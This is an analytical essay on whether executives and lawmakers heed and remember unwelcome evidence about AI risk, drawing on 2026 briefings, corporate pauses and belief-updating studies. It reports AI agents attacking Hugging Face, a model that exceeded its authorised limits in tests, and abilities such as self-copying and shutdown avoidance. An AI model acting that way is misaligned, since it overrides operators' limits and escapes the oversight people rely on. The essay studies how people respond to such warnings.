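Suppose a chief executive reads ten safety test results, six reassuring and four worrying, and judges each fairly. Months later she remembers all six reassuring results but only two of the worrying ones. She now thinks 75 per cent of the results were reassuring, when only 60 per cent were. A safety director who had publicly predicted disaster could make the opposite mistake and forget the reassuring results.

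Shop managers are more like executives than students are, because their pay and reputation depend on the results. But the managers were recalling a grade of their own work, and a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon doesn't grade the chief executive. In the same experiment, managers had more accurate and less flattering memories of a bonus score that depended partly on other shops in their area. An executive may therefore remember a test result better if she sees it as the whole company's result than if she personally championed the model. She can also look up the result if someone wrote it down and she thinks to check.

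### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

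In each case, bad news reached someone with the power to stop work, and that person acted on it. This is better evidence of attention than a download or a speech. But the attack on Hugging Face was public, and OpenAI's executives could hardly have ignored it. The incidents also didn't clearly contradict what the leaders of both companies believed, because they had warned about the dangers of AI for years. The incidents were unwelcome mainly because they threatened the companies' plans.

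The shelved release is a stronger case, because the warning came from the company's own tests and acting on it delayed a product. The decision may still have been partly commercial. Customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions, and another public incident could have led to lawsuits, regulation and a loss of investor confidence. An executive who cared only about profit might have made the same choice. She would still have paid attention to the test, but her choice would not show how she would treat a warning about a model that was both dangerous and profitable.

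Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He may have considered the same evidence as his rivals and concluded that each company could manage the risk by itself. Or he may have dismissed the evidence because a general slowdown would hurt Meta. His statement fits both explanations, and the delay suggests only that he took some warnings about Muse seriously.

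These examples all come from companies' own announcements or press reports, so outsiders cannot calculate how often executives act on bad news. A company that received five serious warnings and acted on four would look the same to them as one that received 100 and acted on four. To tell the two apart, an outside auditor would need a list of all the serious test results, the date each one reached an executive, and what the company did next. The list would also have to include reassuring results, because a company has little reason to announce that it kept an expensive precaution after its own tests found it unnecessary.

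## Which lawmakers attend briefings on AI risk

Whether a lawmaker finds a warning about AI unwelcome depends on what they already believe, and someone who has never considered the subject may just find it new. Attendance at a briefing is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers listen to unwelcome information, unless we have some idea of what they believed beforehand.

Many British parliamentarians seem to have had no settled view on AI risk. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities). One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A few people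 did hold beliefs that her warning contradicted. One parliamentarian, for example, assured ControlAI that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Her estimate is based on people who agreed to a meeting, so it may not describe those who refused or never replied.

Public statements by U.S. lawmakers suggest that members of both parties worry about AI. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, two Democrats and two Republicans, arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, including a classified one in July. After the classified briefing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that AI could make life better, "if it doesn't kill us first", according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI* reports that he also told reporters he had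 an open mind about regulating AI but was hesitant to do so yet.

By September 2026, Republicans in Congress openly disagreed about AI risk. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risks "scary stuff", Representative Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab by AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Politicians choose such words partly for their voters, so the statements are a rough guide to private belief. But they show that an observer can't tell from party membership alone whether a lawmaker would find a warning unwelcome.

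### More than 60 senators in 2023

On 13 September 2023, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums". He ran it with Mike Rounds, a Republican, and invited all 100 senators. Schumer said more than 60 came, according to AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence*. Democrats and independents held 51 seats at the time, so if his count was right, at least ten Republicans attended.

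The speakers included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, and each had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Zuckerberg talked about whether companies should publish their models, and IBM's chief executive argued against licensing AI developers. A senator might have come for any of these subjects, or to see the famous speakers. The turnout is good evidence that senators were interested in AI, but weaker evidence that they wanted to hear warnings about it.

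A forum on 6 December dealt with risk more directly, with experts speaking to senators about "doomsday scenarios", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped lead the series, told a conference that there was less disagreement at the forums than he expected (Fortune, 2023). He was talking about the role of government and the protection of workers, which are easier to agree on than the chance of a catastrophe.

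Hawley refused to attend the September forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He objected to inviting the largest monopolies to advise Congress and then shutting out the public. He had already introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require companies to get a licence for high-risk AI systems. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, testified that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

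Hawley stayed away from the forum because of its format and guest list, and his record before and after it makes it unlikely that he was avoiding the subject. Judged by attendance alone, he would look the same as a senator who didn't want to hear about AI risk at all.

### A House session with mixed evidence

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a round table on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. AP reported that the discussion soon turned to whether AI could destroy humanity. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened by praising the industry and compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

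Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill people, but he wanted the government to pay for serious research on AI safety. People alarmed about extinction and people who thought safety research pointless therefore both heard something that contradicted their views. Among the Democrats, Maxwell Frost said he had no faith that Congress would act in time, and Dave Min feared that AI's effects could bring a revolution.

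Members made these remarks during the session, so the remarks are better evidence of the views they arrived with than of what they learned. Subcommittee members are also expected to attend meetings, so their attendance is weaker evidence of curiosity than attendance at an optional briefing would be.

### The only Republican at Sanders's briefing

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wrote to his colleagues offering an hour-long briefing on AI. He wrote that it would cover a "recent incident" and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for curbs on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers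 who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Sanders invited both parties to the briefing on 16 September, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and Kennedy was the only Republican. SBS News (2026), a South Korean broadcaster, reports this, citing NBC News. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which also relies on NBC, adds that nobody kept minutes, so outsiders know only what participants told reporters. Neither outlet says how many people attended, so the Republican share is unknown.

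Kennedy told reporters that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans, Congress had to take it seriously. He added that he didn't think Congress was ready to try for a global solution. Hours later, he asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent that was meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control. A single objection can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

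Kennedy's concern probably predated the briefing. He had joked about AI killing people three years earlier, and his bill must have been drafted before he heard Hinton speak. He seems to have become more willing to legislate since July 2023, but that change also came before the briefing. Kennedy, Sanders's only Republican guest, therefore already shared much of Sanders's worry.

### Host, party, timing and subject

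The sessions differed in several ways. In the table's last row, the Senate forum figure is based on Schumer's count, and the House round table figure includes only the Republicans whom AP quoted or described.

| | Senate forum, September 2023 | House round table, April 2026 | Sanders's briefing, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Schumer, with a Republican | subcommittee under Republican control | Sanders |
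| Subject | AI policy in general | AI and American power | the dangers of AI |
| Time to next election | 14 months | about seven months | seven weeks |
| Republicans known to have attended | at least ten | at least four | one |

Timing alone can't explain why one party came to the briefing and the other didn't, because Democrats and Republicans faced the same election and calendar. The House had only that week to act before it broke for the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote on the day of the briefing that the chance to legislate before the vote had essentially gone. A busy senator therefore had little immediate use for the information.

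Some Republicans were addressing AI risk that month. Semafor reported that Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Hawley held a hearing on superintelligence two weeks after the briefing. Some Republicans who missed Sanders's event may already have been well informed about the risks.

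Sanders's role as host is a more likely explanation. He had proposed a pause in AI development and was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, so a Republican could reasonably expect to hear the case for his bill. All four researchers on a livestreamed panel he hosted in April had agreed that the best-known warnings were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Attending was also politically risky seven weeks before an election, because an opponent could use it as evidence of sympathy with Sanders.

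Republicans had accepted private meetings about AI with a different kind of guest, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He had dinner with Senate Republicans after declining to testify at a public hearing in June 2026, and had also met them privately the previous December. These facts come from a statement by the Democrat Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that attacks Huang for lobbying against limits on chip sales to China. The comparison supports the idea that the host and guest affect whether lawmakers attend, but the subject was also different, and senators who want to discuss chip exports may have no interest in human extinction.

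Some people on the right were willing to appear with Sanders. The day before his briefing, he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke at a Washington conference that called for curbs on AI (KPCW, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Bannon wasn't running for office, though, and the two men disagreed about what the curbs should be.

The effect of party is harder to isolate. Sanders was an ally of the Democrats he invited, and many of them already shared his concern, so their attendance is not evidence that they are more open to unwelcome information. A fair comparison would need a Republican host to invite both parties to hear, for example, why a trial found no clear sign that chatbots help novices with laboratory work. If Republicans came and Democrats stayed away, both parties would be favoring briefings that were hosted by an ally and matched their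 views.

Democrats won a Senate majority in the November 2026 midterms, so they will choose its committee chairs from January 2027. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, two advocates of AI regulation, want the new leaders to hold public hearings rather than repeat Schumer's private forums. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the secrecy kept the press and the public from understanding the proposals and contributed to Congress's failure to pass them. Public hearings would also produce transcripts that researchers could use to learn who came and what they asked. But senators perform for the cameras, and a member who doubts his party's position may find it easier to ask a naive question in private.

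### How ControlAI won its meetings

ControlAI warns lawmakers one at a time, so they don't have to be seen at a rival's event. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings for British parliamentarians and their staff. She met the parliamentarian in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the sample were members of the House of Commons and 35 per cent of the House of Lords. Most of the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

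The group started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to people who had shown no interest. She offered a 45-minute briefing, wrote again to those who didn't answer, and ended each meeting by asking who else might be interested. Nobody complained about the reminders, and some thanked her for them. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed up, colleagues began to introduce one another, and voters used an online tool to write to their representatives.

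Her experience with reminders helps distinguish inattention from avoidance. A member who ignores two emails and accepts the third was probably busy, because someone who dreads the subject has no more reason to accept the third email than the first. British members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members who never replied could still have been avoiding the subject, however many others agreed to meet.

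García Martínez expected a member's party to make a large difference to how meetings went, but found that their background mattered more. Members who had studied computing, or had worked on environmental problems that require many countries to cooperate, reacted differently from those who had not. This is one campaigner's impression, and party could still influence which members agree to meet her.

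The same organisation has had less direct access in Washington. Over about nine months, it briefed 18 members of Congress but staff from more than 90 congressional offices, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author (2026). When an aide attends, the legislator hears only what the aide decides to pass on.

In Britain, too, the campaign mostly reached people without direct control of policy. According to the assessment, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reason to meet companies they may regulate, and the records don't show what anyone said. Even so, a minister who accepted every invitation would have heard from the industry far more often than from its critics.

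### What 125 signatures measure

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to support a public statement. By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About one in three of the parliamentarians it had briefed had signed by May 2025, and the rate was 48.5 per cent according to a later assessment.

The assessors were not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI could also comment on their draft. The assessors disclose all this and invite criticism. Much of their data comes from ControlAI.

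The 48.5 per cent rate at which meetings produced signatures is lower than 125 divided by 160, or 78 per cent, because it leaves out parliamentarians who signed without a meeting or before one began. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 must have come in some other way. The assessment attributes only five to ten to emails from the public. Many of the other signatories may have followed the example of colleagues, which would fit García Martínez's account of how support spread.

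The number of meetings doesn't measure uptake either, because uptake also depends on how many people ControlAI invited. If each meeting was with a different person, 160 acceptances would be 40 per cent of 400 invitations but 11 per cent of 1,400. The lower figure would match the share of American state legislators who opened the free polling data.

A signing rate of 48.5 per cent is also compatible with almost any amount of persuasion, because some people may have been ready to sign before the briefing:

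share who sign = share already willing + (share not yet willing × share of them persuaded)

If 20 per cent of those briefed were already willing to sign, the briefing persuaded about 36 per cent of the others; if 40 per cent were, it persuaded about 14 per cent. If everyone who signed was already willing, it persuaded nobody. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more willing than those who refuse, and people introduced by a supporter may be more willing still. The share who signed could therefore have risen from a third to nearly half because the audience became friendlier, even if the briefing was no more convincing than before.

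A signature is also an imprecise measure of belief in extinction risk. In the statement's first sentence, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and a sceptic can agree that they did. In the rest, signatories credit specialised AI with benefits, claim that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A parliamentarian who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign because she wants regulation for other reasons, while a minister whom the briefing convinced might refuse because he has to defend the government's policy.

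The assessment compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year, counting from December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would lower ControlAI's rate to 75 a year, still faster than Zero Hour's.

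The assessment treats the novelty of AI risk as a handicap that makes this speed more impressive. Novelty may also have helped, because few British parliamentarians had publicly taken a position on superintelligence, whereas an energy spokesman who has opposed climate laws for a decade has a record to defend. ControlAI could test how much its briefings change minds by asking members for their views beforehand and delaying the briefing for a random half of them.

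### Trump's and Johnson's reasons

Some leaders have heard the warnings and rejected either them or the proposed response. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump replied two days later, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them and calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports.

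Trump's question casts doubt on the executives' motives, so it could be part of a considered rejection of their warnings. The doubt is puzzling, though, because a warning that would ruin the person giving it is usually more believable, since he has little to gain by inventing it. The doubt makes more sense if the executives expect to profit, for example from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, or from investors impressed by talk of powerful AI. British parliamentarians have raised the point about investors with García Martínez, who calls it a fair concern. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

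Distrust of AI companies is also no reason to dismiss evidence from other sources, such as the independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. A leader who distrusts what these companies say about danger should be equally wary of what they say about curing diseases or raising growth. Trump's post doesn't show whether he applies the same standard to both. He has said he favours kill switches for AI, so he may take some dangers seriously while rejecting the most extreme predictions.

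Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, cited the same industry leaders to argue that Congress should act immediately, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). A lawmaker can accept a warning because important people gave it, or reject it because they might profit, without examining the evidence.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came closer to a considered rejection. He said AI was serious and had to be safe, but that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. He also said companies could slow down without the government telling them to. Like Trump at the United Nations, Johnson objected to a remedy. Rand Paul argued similarly against Kennedy's bill, saying that acting before Congress understood the technology could kill innovation.

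However, Johnson objected to a moratorium, and several of the bills before Congress did not propose one. One bill would require outside audits of AI developers, and another would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. His two arguments are also in tension. If the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, a company has much the same reason not to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Johnson could answer that American companies can reach agreements with one another more easily than with Chinese companies, although competition law may limit what they can agree to.

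## Whether information about AI risk changes minds and is remembered

No published trial appears to have given officials or executives material about AI risk and then measured what they believed or remembered. The closest trial recorded whether American legislative offices engaged with emails about AI policy. Researchers have measured beliefs in other groups, such as online workers, German citizens, forecasters and the audience at a public talk.

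In an email trial reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to contact more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a comparison group received background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 10 per cent of the comparison offices had engaged, the rates would be 12.8 per cent for expert information and 13.4 per cent for stories. Offices engaged more in states with less experience of AI. But engagement doesn't show that anyone in an office changed their mind. The trial also predates ChatGPT's release by about a year, as it took place in late 2021 according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*.

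The only evidence on whether staffers remember AI risk information is the impressions of people who have given briefings. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, a pseudonymous advocate, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. One contributor to the piece had heard staffers' recall described as "goldfish memory", and warned that many of them are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. If that is right, an advocate can't tell from a friendly meeting whether anyone will remember it.

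### Online workers who changed their views

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv found that reading about AI can change people's views even when the information is unwelcome. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) recounts how they followed more than 1,500 American workers recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website that offers short paid tasks. In February 2023 they asked the workers whether they would support using algorithms instead of people for government decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should receive food stamps and which prisoners should get parole.

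Three days later, the researchers invited the workers to do a second task, which was to read eight expert comments and rate their tone. They randomly assigned each worker to read mainly about AI's benefits, mainly about its harms, or about fashion. One warning was that an algorithm can discriminate by race without using anyone's race, by relying on related facts such as living in a poor neighbourhood. Each set of AI comments included one that supported the opposite view, so workers who disagreed with the rest could have focused on that one. Four to seven days after the task, the workers answered the questions about government again, in a survey that appeared to come from a different employer.

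Workers who had read about AI's benefits were more supportive of government algorithms than those who had read about fashion, by about 0.04 points on a standardised index of eight answers. Margalit and Raviv call the shifts limited, but their size varied by decision. Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among those who had read about benefits than among the fashion readers, and 8 points lower among those who had read about harms. Views on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

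Workers who were initially sceptical became more supportive after reading about AI's benefits, and those who were initially favourable became less so after reading about its harms. Motivated reasoning would predict the opposite. Reading about benefits had a somewhat larger effect than reading about harms.

Personal experience had no such effect. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a staff member had. Some workers got the better-paid task they wanted, and others did not. Workers who were told that an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in government stayed the same. A lawmaker's experience with a chatbot may similarly have little effect on her views about AI policy, although being assigned a task is a narrow kind of experience.

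The workers were paid to read the comments, whereas a busy official might skip them. They also had no public record to defend, and the comments concerned fairness and accuracy rather than catastrophe. Margalit and Raviv measured attitudes, not recall, so workers could have kept their new opinions but forgotten the reasons for them. A week is also a short time over which to test retention, since the effect of bad news on Zimmermann's students wore off over a month.

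Margalit and Raviv suspect that people were open-minded partly because the parties had not yet taken sides on AI. Democrats and Republicans in their sample held similar views on AI in government. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* also describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan, but investigates whether that will last. If AI becomes a partisan issue, people in a repeat of the experiment could change their views less.

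### Germans who misread results about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, found clear bias in two survey experiments with German citizens, one with 1,692 people and the other with 2,464. They first measured participants' attitudes to AI, then showed them invented results such as these:

| Who processed parking permit applications | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
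|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI | 202 | 41 |

Participants had to say whether AI or the clerks did better. For some, satisfaction was 83 per cent with AI and 78 per cent with the clerks, so the correct answer was AI. Others saw the figures swapped, and a comparison group saw the same figures labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

Compared with people who saw the neutral labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it strongly matched their attitudes to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly clashed with them. Hemesath and Tepe found a similar pattern in a question about the safety of self-driving cars, which used the same figures as the minimum wage table that World Bank staff had misread. On a question about predicting which prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome answers lowered accuracy but welcome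 ones did not raise it.

Support for stricter state regulation of AI distorted people's reading less consistently than their attitude toward AI did. The effect was clear only on the question about prisoners, where accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the answer was unwelcome. A minister's position on regulation may therefore be a poor guide to which AI results she will misread.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with Margalit and Raviv's. The Germans had to work out a conclusion from raw counts, and the researchers checked only whether they got it right, not whether it later changed their attitudes. Margalit and Raviv gave American workers conclusions in plain words and measured their attitudes days later. Many of the Germans, like some of the Danish councillors, may also have guessed in line with their attitudes, since only 52 per cent of answers about parking permits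 were correct and random guessing would get 50 per cent right.

Some tension remains, because someone determined to protect their existing view could also have dismissed the experts' comments. The American workers had little reason to do so, since they were asked to rate each comment's tone rather than decide whether it was true. Officials who have to approve or reject a policy could be more defensive.

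### A talk about extinction at Harvard

Neither experiment concerned the most extreme warnings. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions from the audience.

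Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched 89 attendees' answers to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 5 to 20 per cent. Thirty-five changed their estimate, 29 upwards and six downwards. The median rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

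| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The newcomers' larger shifts fit the updating formula, in which people with less certain priors should give new evidence more weight. Experts had probably heard most of the arguments before, so they had less reason to change their minds. Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, but that was enough to bring down the group's average.

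Chance is a poor explanation for the overall result. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, 29 or more would have raised them in about one of every 17,000 such events. But Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as similar people answering the same two surveys before and after a lecture on another topic, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from other causes. People may have raised their estimates because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they had just heard a speaker who plainly believed the number should be high.

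The audience also chose to come. Its median estimate before the talk was already in the 40 to 60 per cent range, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent when asked a similar question in 2023. Soares's warning therefore matched what many attendees already believed. Starting estimates did not predict whose estimates changed, which suggests that the shift was not confined to people who already agreed with him, but even the doubters had chosen to attend.

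About 180 people attended, so the matched group was only half the audience. Forty people completed the first survey but not the second, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip it, the results would exaggerate the shift. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the study. The second survey took place the same evening, so it did not measure retention.

### Eight weeks of argument between worried and sceptical forecasters

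In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to study each other's arguments for eight weeks. All the worried participants were specialists in relevant fields, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to the institute's report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. A parliamentarian who attends a 45-minute briefing spends about 1 per cent as long on the subject as the median sceptic did.

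Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the two groups moved equally in relative terms, but the worried group accounted for almost all the movement in percentage points. The worried group's odds of catastrophe were still about 210 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 330 times at the start. Many participants also said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

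The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to listen. Each could summarise the other's case well, both during the project and in later surveys. The organisers had hoped to find questions whose answers would narrow the gap between the groups by 2030, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of it. That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations of such abilities before giving much weight to theoretical arguments, while the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one.

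The groups agreed more than their headline estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

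Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The forecasts date from 2023, so they do not show what either group believes now.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and also surveys the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts collected between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

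Superforecasters as a group are therefore not complacent about AI. But these figures do not show that the sceptics changed their minds, because an accident that kills 50 people is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and the 2026 panel is not the same group as the 22 from 2023.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

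| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two ministers could agree with the median expert about everything except the speed of AI progress, and one could still estimate the risk by 2100 to be five times as high as the other does. A report on the safety of current models would do little to narrow that gap.

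Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all the panel's questions, about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that in spring 2026 the institute asked the panel to repeat a forecast from summer 2025. Repeated forecasts can show how beliefs change over a year, but not which information changed them, because panelists read whatever they like between forecasts.

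### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in public debate. They studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme popular with scientists and technologists, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used three AI language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then compared 7,526 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk whose conclusions could not both be true.

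The team counted a disagreement as a root if it did not depend on another disagreement. For comparison, the team calculated how often each kind of disagreement would occur if disagreements arose in proportion to how often speakers used each kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will be true | 10.7% | 25.7% |
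| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disagreements over definitions made up the rest. One example compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who considers the dangers overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

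People disagree for different reasons in other AI debates. Forecasts accounted for nearly half the root disagreements in arguments about jobs, while values accounted for about a third in arguments about AI companions, because people disagreed about what counts as a good relationship.

A finding about today's models is a factual premise, so accepting it may not change the main disagreement over existential risk. A minister alarmed about AI could fully accept a trial's finding that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices no clear help in the laboratory and still expect later models to help. If her overall view stayed the same, that would not mean she had ignored the trial.

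These results come from what podcast guests said in public, and guests may not share all their real reasons. Koçak and colleagues respond that their method recovers unstated values, and that the forecasters' eight-week project reached a similar conclusion. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this review did not test how the models sorted millions of words of argument into kinds of disagreement.

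### Whether small movement shows bias

A person can change her mind about part of an argument and barely change her final estimate. The forecasting project found four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster and a sceptic each estimate the chance of the bad outcome at each step, given the steps before it, and multiply:

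Worried: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 24 per cent

Sceptical: 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.14 per cent

The two forecasters' final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, although their estimates for each step differ by a factor of five at most. If the worried forecaster persuaded the sceptic to double her estimate for AI's goals, from 0.15 to 0.3, the sceptic's final estimate would rise only to 0.27 per cent. An observer who saw only the final estimates could easily call the sceptic closed-minded.

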